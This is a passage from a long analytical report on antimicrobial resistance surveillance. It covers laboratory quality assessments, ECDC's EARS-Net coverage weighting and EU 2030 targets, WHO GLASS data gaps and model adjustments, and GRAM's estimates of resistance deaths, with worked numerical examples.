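They advise looking for the enzyme whatever the isolate's category. EUCAST publishes screening cut-offs for carbapenemases, which are stricter than the clinical breakpoints. For meropenem, the screening cut-off is a zone of less than 28 mm, while an isolate counts as susceptible from 22 mm. A laboratory would report an isolate with a 24 mm zone as susceptible but would also test it for a carbapenemase. An error of a millimetre or two at the clinical breakpoint then matters less, because the laboratory has already selected the isolate for testing.

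### Programmes in Asia

DTU also publishes the results of EQAsia, a programme for laboratories in South and Southeast Asia. WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization are on its steering committee. DTU National Food Institute's *11th EQAsia External Quality Assessment trial* describes the 2025 trial, which included *Salmonella*, *Enterococcus*, *Campylobacter* and the gonorrhoea bacterium. Unlike the EARS-Net exercise, EQAsia also covers bacteria that matter mainly in food and animals.

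Another EQAsia exercise, DTU National Food Institute's *5th EQAsia Matrix EQA*, also from 2025, tested an earlier step by having participants find resistant *E. coli* in cultures that imitate meat samples. EARS-Net laboratories receive pure cultures, so their scores don't measure how well they recover bacteria from a patient's blood. Where laboratories lack reliable media or trained staff, the recovery step may lose more information than the susceptibility test does.

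In *Strengthening antimicrobial resistance diagnostics in National Reference Laboratories across One Health*, Abegaz, Al-mir and colleagues combined EQA in the same region with an assessment of each laboratory's quality management and support aimed at the weaknesses it found. The small gains on Europe's repeated strains suggest that this could be worthwhile, because a laboratory that learns its amikacin result was wrong still has to find out whether the agar, the machine or the technique caused the error.

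### Whether laboratories take extra care

Laboratories know when they are handling EQA strains, so a supervisor may give the swabs to the best technician or repeat a test that looks odd. If so, the scores overstate the quality of everyday work. DTU tells participants in its protocol to use their routine procedures, but this cannot prevent a technician from taking extra care.

Extra care would mostly prevent slips, such as a mislabelled plate or a letter typed into the wrong box. It would do much less to prevent errors caused by a batch of agar with the wrong mineral content, a machine that reads one drug too high, or an old breakpoint table. The large errors in 2024 and 2025 look like the second kind, since most laboratories in many countries made the same mistake on the same strain. The 32 Italian laboratories that did not use the current table had evidently not prepared thoroughly for the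 exercise.

Other features of EQA make laboratories look worse than they are in daily practice. Most isolates from patients, like those in St. Louis, are easy to classify, but EQA organisers include strains that are near breakpoints or have rare resistance mechanisms. The 2024 figure of 91.7 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often a hospital report is correct. In an EQA, a laboratory also has to give its own answer for a puzzling isolate that it would normally send to a specialist.

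Because laboratories may take extra care with strains they know are a test, a high score does not prove that their routine work is good. A low score on an easy result still suggests poor routine work, because a laboratory that fails when it knows it is being tested is unlikely to do better when it doesn't. To measure the effect of extra care directly, an organiser would have to disguise some strains as patients' samples and compare the answers with those for the marked swabs. EARS-Net cannot make that comparison because its strains arrive in labelled packages with a cover letter.

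## EARS-Net: routine reporting under one standard in Europe

In daily work, laboratories test whatever bacteria local doctors send them, rather than the identical strains they all receive in an EQA. EARS-Net removes one source of difference between these routine results by accepting only EUCAST categories. It cannot control which patients doctors test or which hospitals report, and most of ECDC's warnings about its figures concern those two problems.

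### What countries send

ECDC removes repeat isolates from the same patient. More than 99 percent of the remaining isolates come from blood and the rest from cerebrospinal fluid, so ECDC treats the total as a count of bloodstream infections. Countries that cannot collect results from every laboratory may report results from a selected group.

The records contain no clinical history, so ECDC cannot tell what illness a patient had or whether the patient recovered. For some drugs, EUCAST sets separate breakpoints for meningitis, and ECDC does not know which set a laboratory applied. ECDC expects this to have little effect because so few isolates come from meningitis cases.

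Gaps in testing matter more because, if a laboratory tests a drug only on isolates that already resist others, the resistance percentage describes only those isolates. ECDC therefore does not publish a percentage for a country with fewer than 20 isolates tested, and it adds a warning to a country's incidence figure if laboratories tested fewer than 90 percent of isolates.

The problem is worst for the newest drugs. In 2024 ECDC began a pilot collection of results for five of them, including cefiderocol, but only for carbapenem-resistant isolates. So few countries supplied data that ECDC published no European figure. Yet when DTU surveyed 269 laboratories in spring 2025, only 22 had run no such tests or did not know how many they had run. Laboratories in at least 20 countries tested cefiderocol on all four species concerned. Many results evidently exist in hospital computers but never reach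 the European database.

### From partial coverage to a national rate

To calculate the EU rate, ECDC divides each country's reported resistant cases by the share of its population that the reporting laboratories cover, adds the results and divides by the EU's population. In 2024 Romania's laboratories covered 15 percent of the country's population, so each reported Romanian case counted as 1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7 cases in the EU total, compared with one for each Danish case.

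| Country, 2024 | Coverage | Weight of one reported case | Representativeness (regions / hospitals / isolates) | Blood-culture sets per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 100% | 1.0 | High / High / High | 265.8 |
| Lithuania | 100% | 1.0 | High / High / High | 14.6 |
| Italy | 67% | 1.5 | High / High / High | 65.7 |
| France | 57% | 1.8 | High / High / High | 61.5 |
| Germany | 50% | 2.0 | High / High / High | no data |
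| Bulgaria | 45% | 2.2 | Medium / Medium / Medium | 12.2 |
| Spain | 29% | 3.4 | Medium / High / High | 588.1 |
| Poland | 20% | 5.0 | Medium / Medium / High | 57.7 |
| Romania | 15% | 6.7 | Low / Low / Low | 32.9 |

For the three representativeness ratings, countries judge for themselves whether their reporting laboratories cover all the main regions, whether the hospitals those laboratories serve resemble the national mix, and whether the isolates resemble the bacteria that cause invasive infections in those hospitals. Twenty-three of the 30 countries rated themselves High on all three.

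The six most populous EU members all have coverage of 67 percent or less, while Estonia, Slovenia and Malta all have 95 percent or more. The EU total therefore depends heavily on dividing reported cases by coverage, and the coverage figures are rough because national officials estimate them and hospital catchment areas overlap. If Romania's true coverage were 12 percent instead of 15, its estimated incidence would be 25 percent higher, while a three-point error in Denmark would change its figure by about 3 percent.

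Dividing by coverage also assumes that hospitals outside the network resemble those inside it. Suppose a network covers 20 percent of a country's population, all through large teaching hospitals, and the people it covers have 10 resistant infections per 100,000. The rate among everyone else is 4. The true national rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, but dividing by coverage gives an estimate of 10. This is why a Medium or Low rating for hospitals matters as much as the coverage percentage, and ECDC marks the incidence of any country that rates itself below High on any of the three.

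ECDC also estimates missing data. When a country gives no coverage figure for a year, ECDC uses the one from the nearest available year. France did not report isolate-level data for some combinations of bacterium and drug in 2023, so ECDC used the average of the French counts for 2022 and 2024 in the EU totals. The EU series therefore would not show a sharp rise or fall in resistant infections in France that year.

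### Two official figures for Ireland

Ireland's Health Protection Surveillance Centre (HPSC) collects results from the country's hospital laboratories and forwards them to ECDC. Two laboratories still used CLSI guidelines at the end of 2024, according to HPSC's *Antimicrobial Resistance (EARS-Net) Data in Ireland*. HPSC includes patients from these laboratories in its national report but excludes them from the data it sends to ECDC, so the two bodies publish slightly different counts, percentages and rates for the same country and year. HPSC dates the requirement to use EUCAST guidelines to 2022, while ECDC dates it to the data for 2019.

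The rule reduces coverage. Of Ireland's 36 laboratories, 32 reported to HPSC for 2024. Excluding the two that use CLSI would have left ECDC with data from 30. For the drugs in the EU's targets, the gain in comparability may be small. In Zürich the two standards agreed on ceftriaxone in *E. coli* and diverged most on amoxicillin-clavulanate, for which EARS-Net publishes no *E. coli* figure. The rule is still sensible for a network of thirty countries, because ECDC could not check every drug each year to see where mixing standards does no harm.

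HPSC has proposed accepting data only from laboratories that use EUCAST, starting with the 2025 data. That would make the two Irish figures agree, but unless the two laboratories switch, their patients would drop out of the national count as well. Since HPSC also receives MICs, it could in principle reclassify some of these laboratories' results with the EUCAST table where the two test methods match.

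Ireland also offers a test of the coverage correction. Four laboratories, two of them serving large specialist hospitals, sent nothing for 2024 because they were short of staff, and coverage fell from 96 to 82 percent. Reported isolates fell 12 percent, from 6,980 to 6,138, although the 31 laboratories that reported in both years reported 4 percent more isolates in 2024. Dividing by coverage gives 7,271 isolates for 2023 (6,980 ÷ 0.96) and 7,485 for 2024 (6,138 ÷ 0.82), a rise of 3 percent, close to the 4 percent in the matched laboratories. The correction worked for the total number of infections, but it may work less well for resistant ones if specialist hospitals see more of them.

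ECDC gives Ireland's 2024 coverage as 85 percent, compared with HPSC's 82 percent, although ECDC should have had data from fewer Irish laboratories. A late submission could explain the difference, as could the way ECDC averages coverage over six species. For the same number of cases, using 85 percent instead of 82 percent gives an incidence about 4 percent lower, a difference as large as many year-to-year changes.

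### The targets and the 2025 figures

In 2023 EU governments agreed to cut the incidence of three kinds of resistant bloodstream infection from 2019 levels by 2030. The targets are 15 percent for MRSA (*S. aureus* resistant to meticillin and nearly all related drugs), 10 percent for *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins such as ceftriaxone, and 5 percent for *K. pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems. ECDC published the results for 2025 on 18 November 2026. *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues, 2026), written by five ECDC staff, compared them with the targets the next day. The 2019 values below are derived from the targets.

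| Infections per 100,000 people, EU | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2019 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA | 5.63 | 4.50 | 4.56 | −19.0% | 4.79 |
| Cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* | 10.42 | 11.08 | 12.13 | +16.4% | 9.38 |
| Carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* | 2.18 | 3.50 | 3.75 | +72.0% | 2.07 |

All three rose between 2024 and 2025. To reach the targets, *E. coli* would now have to fall by 23 percent and *K. pneumoniae* by 45 percent. MRSA remains below its limit but has risen for two years. Only three countries have reached their own recommended target for *E. coli* and five for *K. pneumoniae*, compared with 14 for MRSA.

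In percentage terms, *K. pneumoniae* looks far worse than *E. coli*, but the number of additional infections is similar. Compared with 2019, there were 1.57 more infections per 100,000 people from *K. pneumoniae* and 1.71 more from *E. coli*. In a population of about 450 million, that is between 7,000 and 8,000 more of each a year. *K. pneumoniae* is still the greater worry because fewer drugs remain to treat it. Giske and colleagues point out that these bacteria increasingly make the carbapenemase NDM, against which many of Europe's newly authorised antibiotics have little or no effect.

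Countries can correct their old data, so each year's report replaces the last. ECDC first published the 2024 incidences as 4.48, 11.03 and 3.51, slightly different from the figures in the table. Comparing the new 2025 figures with these original ones gives a slightly wrong estimate of the change.

### Reading the trends

The *K. pneumoniae* trend is the best supported of the three. Every comparison ECDC has published shows an increase from 2019, of almost 50 percent by 2022, 61 percent by 2024 and 72 percent by 2025, and the increase is statistically significant. No plausible error in coverage would produce a rise of that size across the whole EU. Giske and colleagues report that genetic comparisons of the bacteria show spread within hospitals, between hospitals and across borders.

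The *E. coli* series shows the risk of declaring success early. ECDC (2023) concluded from the 2022 data that the EU had already reached its target of a 10 percent reduction. The fall since 2019 was 16.8 percent, according to Times of Malta's *Reducing antibiotic resistance*. A year later the incidence was above the target again. If corrections have not changed the 2022 figure much, the incidence was about 8.7 per 100,000 that year and has since risen by about 40 percent.

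ECDC's usual trend test fits a steady yearly change to the series, so it can miss a fall followed by a rise. For *E. coli* from 2019 to 2024, it found no significant trend because the early decline offset the later increase. The decline coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how people mixed, how often they took antibiotics and how hospitals worked. EARS-Net cannot separate the effects of these changes.

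Giske and colleagues say the indicators reflect the outcome of efforts against resistance, not its causes, and that changes in surveillance also affect the figures. Taking more blood cultures, for example, raises the incidence but barely changes the resistance percentage, so comparing the two measures helps detect such a change. In Ireland, *E. coli* infections rose by 6 percent from 2023 to 2024 in the laboratories that reported both years, and the cephalosporin-resistant share across all laboratories rose from 10.3 to 11.7 percent. More infections or more cultures therefore explain only part of the increase in resistant cases.

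Laboratories that join or leave the network can also create a trend in the percentages. ECDC therefore repeats its trend tests on the percentages using only the laboratories that reported in all five years. This sometimes leaves far fewer isolates, and it works only if a country keeps the same code for each laboratory from year to year.

Trends from single countries with low coverage need the most careful interpretation. ABC Color's *El ECDC insta a actuar para proteger eficiencia de antibióticos* (2026) reports that resistant *E. coli* infections in Spain rose by 76.1 percent between 2019 and 2025, and resistant *K. pneumoniae* infections by 67.1 percent. Spanish coverage was 29 percent in 2024. If the 2019 estimate was sound and reported coverage was still 29 percent in 2025, the laboratories would actually have had to serve 51 percent of the population for a coverage error to explain the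 whole *E. coli* rise. That is unlikely, but a smaller error combined with more blood cultures could account for a good part of the rise.

### Why ECDC warns against comparing countries

Different breakpoints no longer explain the gaps between countries, and the EQA results suggest that laboratory accuracy explains little of them. In their joint summary, *Surveillance of antimicrobial resistance in Europe, 2024 data*, ECDC and WHO's European office still urge caution in comparing countries, because each national system has its own protocols and practices.

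Differences in blood-culture rates are one reason that the incidence of resistant infections is hard to compare between countries. Danish hospitals took 265.8 sets per 1,000 patient-days in 2024 and Bulgarian hospitals 12.2, a 22-fold difference. Lithuania's laboratories cover the entire population, yet hospitals there took only 14.6. Dividing by coverage does not account for infections that were never cultured, so a low incidence in Lithuania is weaker evidence of few resistant infections than the same incidence in Denmark.

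The culture rates are not fully comparable either. ECDC acknowledges that the definitions of a culture set and a patient-day may differ between and within countries. Spain's rate of 588.1 would mean more than one set for every two patient-days, which may partly reflect how Spanish hospitals count. Austria, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands supplied no rate.

Giske and colleagues also mention differences in patients' age structure and susceptibility to infection. A country with more elderly people will have more bloodstream infections, and one whose network draws mostly on hospitals with many intensive-care beds will have more resistant infections. ECDC publishes the share of isolates from intensive care and breaks results down by age and sex, but it does not adjust its main incidence figures for these differences. Ireland recorded no admission date for 43 percent of patients in 2024, so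 HPSC could not tell whether they had caught their infections in hospital.

Large differences between countries remain credible despite these doubts. In 2024 the incidence of carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* ranged from 0.02 to 20.31 per 100,000 across the EU, a thousandfold difference, whereas Denmark's culture rate is 22 times Bulgaria's. Ranking two countries with incidences of 3 and 4 per 100,000 is much less trustworthy, particularly if surveillance in one of them covers a fifth of the population.

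### From the sample to the published figure

The calendar for the 2024 data went as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January to December 2024 | Doctors take samples, and laboratories report to them within days |
| From 28 April 2025 | Countries upload results through ECDC's new reporting platform |
| 19 August 2025 | ECDC retrieves the data for analysis |
| November 2025 | ECDC publishes the annual report |

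A sample from January 2024 was more than 22 months old when it appeared in a European figure, and one from December was nearly 11 months old. The 2025 data followed the same timetable. A summary was ready in October 2026, but ECDC released the full report on 18 November, European Antibiotic Awareness Day, which falls on the same date each year and draws press coverage.

For a sample taken in the middle of the year, about six of the 16 or 17 months pass before the reporting year ends. Uploading faster would therefore help less than collecting results quarterly or monthly. More frequent collection would require hospitals to connect their laboratory computers to the national system.

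When a doctor treats a patient with a bloodstream infection, the patient's own test result arrives within a few days. Until then, the best guide is the hospital's recent resistance record. EARS-Net's national percentages are a poor substitute because they date from the year before last and combine hospitals with very different patients.

Reporting delays matter more to a health ministry when resistance is changing quickly. The incidence of carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* has grown by an average of 9.5 percent a year since 2019. If it continued at that pace after 2025, it had already reached about 4.2 per 100,000 by the time ECDC published the 2025 figure of 3.75. That difference would not change the case for action, but the delay does more harm when a ministry wants to know whether a measure works. The first full year of a hospital hygiene programme that starts in January 2027 will appear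 in the European figures in November 2028, and the 2030 result will probably come in November 2031. Ministries that wait for EARS-Net data before adjusting a programme will have time for one correction, or at most two, before the 2030 deadline.

Containing an outbreak requires a response within weeks, so annual data cannot help. ECDC's director, Pamela Rendi-Wagner, cited faster genomic surveillance as one way to reverse the trend, according to ABC Color.

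### CAESAR, the network for the rest of the region

The Central Asian and European Surveillance of Antimicrobial Resistance network (CAESAR) does similar work for countries in WHO's European region outside the EU and the European Economic Area. Fourteen of these countries reported data for 2024. CAESAR's methods are compatible with those of EARS-Net, which began accepting *S. aureus* and enterococci from cerebrospinal fluid with the 2019 data so that the two networks' rules would match. WHO's European office runs an EQA for CAESAR laboratories, which had ten rounds between 2013 and 2023. The office's reports include a guide to how reliable and representative the data are.

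The full regional report takes longer to appear than ECDC's. WHO Europe (2026) covers the 2023 data and came out at least two years after that year ended. The ten-page joint summary of the 2024 data had already appeared in November 2025.

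## WHO GLASS: global reporting with large gaps, and the models that fill them

EARS-Net can require one standard because laboratories in its thirty member countries use it. WHO has to work with the data countries can supply, so GLASS combines results from hospital networks of very different size and quality. WHO uses statistical models to make the figures more comparable.

### What countries send

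To join GLASS, a country names a coordinating centre, a national reference laboratory and at least one surveillance site, usually a hospital or clinic. Doctors at these sites take samples as part of routine care, and once a year the coordinating centre sends WHO the results, either as totals or as anonymous records of individual patients. WHO's *GLASS manual for antimicrobial resistance surveillance in common bacteria causing human infection* (2023) extended reporting to samples from cerebrospinal fluid and the lower airways, and to five more bacteria, including *P. aeruginosa* and the bacterium that causes typhoid.

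WHO accepts both isolate-based and sample-based data but encourages countries to send the second. If a hospital takes blood from 1,000 patients and finds *E. coli* in 40 of them, 10 of whom have a resistant strain, isolate-based data cover only the 40 and give a resistance percentage of 25. Sample-based data cover all 1,000 and also show that 1 percent of the patients tested had resistant *E. coli*. If the hospital tests only its 300 sickest patients the next year and finds eight resistant isolates among 20, the resistance percentage rises to 40. Only the sample-based data would show that testing had fallen by 70 percent.

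GLASS accepts results under either standard, and the review *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* gives a split of 68 percent for EUCAST and 32 percent for CLSI. The summary of WHO's 2025 report describes adjustments for population structure, surveillance coverage and the mix of patients over time, but not for the choice of standard. That choice matters little for most drugs, but for a few it can more than double the resistance percentage. When a country sends only totals, WHO lacks the MICs needed to recalculate them.

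### Who reported, and when

For 2023, 104 countries and territories sent resistance data to GLASS, up from 25 for 2016. They are home to more than 70 percent of the world's population, but their surveillance sites treat only a small part of it. Three of the 104 are territories, so 101 of WHO's 194 member states reported and 93, or 48 percent, did not. *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide*, from the Pan American Health Organization (WHO's office for the Americas), also gives the 48 percent figure.

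| WHO region | Member states that reported for 2023 | Median resistance |
|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 10 of 11 | 31.1% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 16 of 21 | 30.0% |
| Africa | 27 of 47 | 19.6% |
| Americas | 7 of 35 | 14.7% |
| Europe | 31 of 53 | 10.2% |
| Western Pacific | 10 of 27 | 9.1% |

About 60 percent of the 55 member states of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, send resistance data, according to AMR Insights' *Participation of South Centre Member Countries in the WHO GLASS* (2026). That is slightly more than the worldwide share, so poverty alone does not explain which countries report. Participation is lowest in the Americas, where the regional figure is based on seven countries. *Prioritization of antimicrobial resistance surveillance of gram-negative pathogens* lists Paraguay, Ecuador, Suriname and Belize among the Latin American countries that contribute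 no resistance data.

Many of the countries that do report have weak surveillance systems. Only 48 of the 104 told WHO that they had all the core components it recommends, including quality assurance for the reference laboratory and the wider network, and adherence to an international testing standard. The global estimates still include data from the other 56.

WHO published the 2023 figures in October 2025, 21 months after the year ended. Its *2022 GLASS report* (2022) had a similar delay, with 2020 data appearing in December 2022. The publication list on WHO's *Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS)* shows no global resistance report between the two, and in July 2026 the 2025 report was still the latest listed. In November 2026, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was still citing the 2023 figure, according to KBC's *WHO warns of gaps in global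 flight against antimicrobial resistance* (2026). By then the newest global data were about three to four years old, while ECDC was publishing European data for 2025.

### What "one in six" measures

WHO found that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 were resistant to antibiotics. Its report draws on more than 23 million infections that countries reported from 2016 to 2023.

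The figure of one in six comes from a median of 17.2 percent. WHO estimated a resistance percentage for each of 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and antibiotic, then took the middle value. A quarter of the combinations were at or below 3.5 percent and a quarter at or above 39.5 percent. Five of WHO's global estimates show how such a median behaves:

| Infection, bacterium and drug | Resistance |
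|---|---|
| Gonorrhoea, ceftriaxone | 0.3% |
| Bloodstream, *E. coli*, imipenem | 2.4% |
| Bloodstream, *K. pneumoniae*, imipenem | 16.7% |
| Bloodstream, *S. aureus*, meticillin | 27.1% |
| Bloodstream, *E. coli*, third-generation cephalosporins | 44.8% |

The median of these five is 16.7 percent. Adding ciprofloxacin for gonorrhoea, at 75.0 percent, would raise it to 21.9 percent even if resistance did not change. Each combination counts once, however many people have the infection, and one *E. coli* infection can contribute to several combinations, so the median is not the share of infections that resist treatment. Three-quarters of gonorrhoea infections resist ciprofloxacin, but WHO's median for gonorrhoea is about 0.8 percent because resistance to four of the six drugs is below 1 percent.

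Figures for single combinations of bacterium and drug are more useful to doctors and ministries. In the African region, more than 70 percent of *E. coli* and *K. pneumoniae* bloodstream infections resist third-generation cephalosporins, which are often the first choice for suspected sepsis. How well such figures represent all patients depends on which patients had their blood cultured.

### Two hospitals in one town

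Two hypothetical hospitals each treat 1,000 patients with *E. coli* infections, of which 200 are resistant and 800 are susceptible. Every patient receives the same first antibiotic, which fails in 70 percent of resistant infections and 10 percent of susceptible ones. The North hospital cultures everyone on arrival. The South hospital has little money for tests, so it cultures only the patients whose treatment has failed.

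| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant isolates | 200 | 140 |
| Susceptible isolates | 800 | 80 |
| All isolates | 1,000 | 220 |
| Resistance percentage | 20% | 64% |

South's resistance percentage is more than three times North's, but South finds 60 fewer resistant infections. A ministry might tell doctors to abandon an antibiotic that would work for four in five patients if it relied on South's percentage, and would underestimate how common resistant infections are if it relied on South's count.

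If a grant lets South also culture half of the patients who recovered on the first antibiotic, it adds 30 resistant and 360 susceptible isolates, and its percentage becomes 170 ÷ 610, or 28 percent. The reported fall from 64 to 28 percent would look like a public health success, although only the testing had changed.

WHO lists other ways in which routine data can mislead:

- Countries often begin with large city hospitals, which treat the most severe and most heavily pretreated patients.
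- A culture can grow bacteria that merely live on the patient or contaminated the sample.
- People who buy antibiotics from a pharmacy and never visit a clinic are missing altogether.

Data from city hospitals can be accurate for those hospitals, but WHO points out that it is a mistake to use the data to write treatment guidelines for rural clinics.

Across 95 countries, median resistance in bloodstream infections falls as surveillance coverage rises (correlation −0.74), where coverage is the number of infections with susceptibility results per million people. Selective testing would produce this pattern. But resistance also falls as access to essential health services improves (correlation −0.77), and countries that test little tend to have crowded hospitals, poor sanitation and unreliable drug supplies, all of which can spread resistance. The two correlations are too similar to show whether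 selective testing or these conditions matter more.

WHO's review of published studies does not settle the question either. The studies often reported even higher resistance than GLASS, but WHO thinks they probably also overrepresent large referral hospitals, which would make them a poor check for the same bias in GLASS.

Prevalence surveys could distinguish between the two explanations. In WHO's proposed design, a country draws a random sample of hospitals, including some without a laboratory. For up to a year, staff take blood from every patient who meets a fixed definition of suspected infection and send it to the nearest reliable laboratory. The country can then compare the result with its routine figures.

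To estimate a resistance percentage near 50 to within 5 points either way, such a survey needs about 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384 isolates of the bacterium. If one blood culture in ten is positive and a quarter of the positives are *E. coli*, researchers must take blood cultures from about 15,400 patients. The real number would be higher, because patients in the same hospital tend to carry related bacteria. The survey would still miss people who never reach a hospital.

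South Korea's national system, Kor-GLASS, collects all eligible isolates except repeats from ten general hospitals and sends them to analysis centres that each specialise in certain bacteria, according to *Antimicrobial Resistance of Major Clinical Pathogens Isolated from General Hospitals*. This removes differences between hospital laboratories and prevents anyone from forwarding only the interesting isolates, but it cannot correct for doctors who do not take a sample.

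### How WHO adjusts the raw figures

Most countries have no survey, so WHO adjusts their routine data with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to produce a range of plausible values. Gwen Knight of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine outlines the method in a commentary (Knight, in *WHO’s 2025 GLASS Report*). The model estimates how resistance varies with patients' age and sex and with surveillance coverage. WHO then uses these relationships to estimate what a country's resistance percentage would be with a standard age structure and higher coverage.

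A simplified example with invented numbers shows the two main adjustments. A country reports 400 isolates, 300 from older patients and 100 from younger patients. Resistance is 40 percent among the isolates from older patients and 20 percent among those from younger patients.

1. The raw percentage is (120 + 20) ÷ 400 = 35 percent.
2. If the standard population has equal numbers of infections in the two age groups, the adjusted percentage is (40 + 20) ÷ 2 = 30 percent.
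3. Suppose the data from all countries show that the odds of resistance halve with each tenfold increase in coverage. The country reports 50 infections per million people, and the reference level is 500. Its odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. Half of that is 0.21, which corresponds to 18 percent.

The model's adjustments lower the country's figure from 35 to 18 percent, mostly through the third step. That step is right only if low coverage itself inflates the figures. If crowded hospitals also raise resistance in the country, the model subtracts some real resistance along with the bias. If selective testing explained only half of the association between low coverage and high resistance (on the logarithmic scale that such models use), the correct figure would be 23 percent.

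WHO publishes a 95 percent credible interval with each estimate. For carbapenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae* from blood in South-East Asia, the estimate is 41.2 percent, with an interval of 30.3 to 53.1 percent. These intervals cover only the uncertainty that the model represents, so they would not account for a wrong assumption about why low-coverage countries report more resistance, or for a mixture of breakpoints.

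Knight considers the report the most rigorous global picture so far but says the models capture the biases only "somewhat". She hopes a forthcoming scientific report will release some of the underlying results. Outsiders could then see how much the coverage adjustment changed each country's estimates.

She finds the trends more convincing than the levels. As countries test more people, they should pick up more mild and susceptible infections, which would lower the resistance percentage, as it did at the South hospital. A rise despite wider testing therefore suggests a real increase. WHO estimates that the number of bloodstream infections with test results grew by a median of 20 percent a year from 2016 to 2023. Over the last five of those years, the share of *K. pneumoniae* resistant to imipenem rose by 15.3 percent a year, enough to double it over that period.

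Knight's argument is good, but it depends on new sites resembling the old ones or having less resistance. A country that begins with a few well-run hospitals and later adds crowded ones could report a rise in resistance that comes from the expansion. WHO warns that gradually adding sites may affect trends. Europe's separate data also show a steep increase in carbapenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae*, so that rise is unlikely to be an artefact. WHO found no clear global trend in third-generation cephalosporin resistance in *E. coli*.

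### What the completeness score measures

WHO also scores how complete each country's data are. The average for the 104 countries was 53.8 percent. Dawn's *AMR data* describes four domains:

- how far the country has built its national surveillance system
- how much of the country the surveillance covers
- whether it has data on all four types of infection in the report (bloodstream, urinary, gastrointestinal and gonorrhoea)
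- whether laboratory results come with clinical, demographic and epidemiological details

According to Dawn, Pakistan's data were complete on the last two but needed improvement on national coverage, health infrastructure, and inpatients and outpatients. Complete data can still be inaccurate, because a country could submit every field for every patient while its laboratories use an old breakpoint table or faulty agar. The score reflects quality control only indirectly, through what countries tell WHO about their systems.

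One of the indicators that WHO proposed in 2023 would favour selective testing. To judge whether hospitals take enough blood cultures, WHO estimates the number from the confirmed infections, assuming that one culture in ten is positive. WHO would estimate that a hospital with 200 confirmed infections had taken 2,000 cultures. If the hospital sampled only very ill patients and one culture in five was positive, it would have taken 1,000, and the indicator would make it look twice as thorough as it was. Asking countries for the number of cultures would avoid this, although many may not have counted them.

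### Estimating deaths

GLASS measures resistance among tested infections but not the number of deaths it causes. The best-known estimates of deaths come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project, which the University of Oxford runs with the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. GRAM published its first global estimates, for 2019, in *The Lancet* in 2022. It published a second set in 2024, covering 1990 to 2021 with forecasts to 2050.

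For the first study, GRAM assembled 471 million records or isolates from hospital databases, surveillance networks, published studies and other sources. For the second it had 520 million. No country records deaths from resistance completely, so GRAM builds them up in steps. A made-up country with 100,000 deaths involving infection illustrates the method:

1. Estimate which kind of infection was involved. If 30 percent were bloodstream infections, that is 30,000 deaths.
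2. Estimate which bacterium caused them. If *E. coli* caused 20 percent, that is 6,000 deaths.
3. Estimate the share of *E. coli* infections that are resistant.
4. Estimate how much more likely a patient is to die if the infection is resistant. Suppose the risk is 1.5 times as high.
5. Calculate the deaths under two alternatives, one in which every resistant infection is susceptible instead and one in which those infections do not occur.

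The first alternative gives the deaths attributable to resistance, and the second gives the deaths associated with it. If *r* is the resistant share and *k* is the relative risk, the attributable fraction of deaths is *r*(*k* − 1) ÷ (1 + *r*(*k* − 1)), and the associated fraction is *rk* ÷ (1 + *r*(*k* − 1)). The table applies these formulas to the resistance percentages from the invented town's two hospitals.

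| Resistance percentage in step 3 | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (everyone cultured) | about 550 | about 1,640 |
| 64% (only failures cultured) | about 1,450 | about 4,360 |

Sampling bias in the laboratory data would therefore multiply the estimated deaths by about 2.7, unless someone corrected it.

GRAM estimated 1.27 million attributable deaths (uncertainty interval 0.91 to 1.71 million) and 4.95 million associated deaths in 2019, and 1.14 million and 4.71 million in 2021. In its main forecast, resistance directly causes 39 million deaths from 2025 to 2050, an average of 1.5 million a year. Down To Earth's *79th World Health Assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance* (2026) gives this as "up to 39 million", but 39 million is GRAM's central estimate, with an interval from 33 to 46 million. The forecast assumes that recent trends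 continue, so a new class of antibiotics or a rapidly spreading resistant strain could make it badly wrong.

### The dispute over countries without data

GRAM estimated that western sub-Saharan Africa had the highest death rate from resistance in 2019, at 27.3 per 100,000 people, but large parts of sub-Saharan Africa send GLASS little or no data. Where GRAM has no resistance data, its model predicts the resistance percentage from factors such as antibiotic consumption, then adjusts it towards data from nearby countries and years. The estimate for a country without a working bacteriology laboratory therefore depends heavily on data from its neighbours, which may come from a few city hospitals.

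A British government review led by the economist Jim O'Neill had earlier forecast 10 million deaths a year by 2050, and this forecast raised similar doubts. Marlieke de Kraker, Andrew Stewardson and Stephan Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance by 2050?*, questioned the value of forecasts that start from unreliable estimates of the present. GRAM, which had far more data than O'Neill's team, forecasts 1.9 million attributable deaths in 2050, less than a fifth of O'Neill's figure. The size of the difference supports the critics' doubts.

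For its 2019 estimates, GRAM also assumed that the relative risk of death from a given kind of resistance was the same everywhere, though many of the hospital records used to estimate that risk came from richer countries. Resistance to a first-line drug may be far deadlier in a district hospital without a second-line drug than in a hospital that has one. Where the first-line drug is also out of stock, resistance to it may make no difference. The assumption could therefore lead GRAM to overestimate deaths from resistance in some countries and underestimate them in others.

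The GRAM researchers acknowledge that data from poor countries are scarce. They report wide uncertainty intervals and use cross-validation, in which they fit the model to part of the data and check its predictions against the rest. This is a good test of how well the model fills gaps between similar places, but a weaker one for countries with no data, where there are no results to check against. It also cannot reveal a bias common to both parts of the data.

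A more persuasive defence is that a government deciding where to spend money will assume some figure for countries without data. Leaving them blank in effect assumes zero deaths where the true number is probably high. GRAM's global total and its ranking of the most dangerous bacteria are reasonable guides for such decisions, but its figure for a single country with few laboratories should not be the baseline for judging whether that country's policy has worked.

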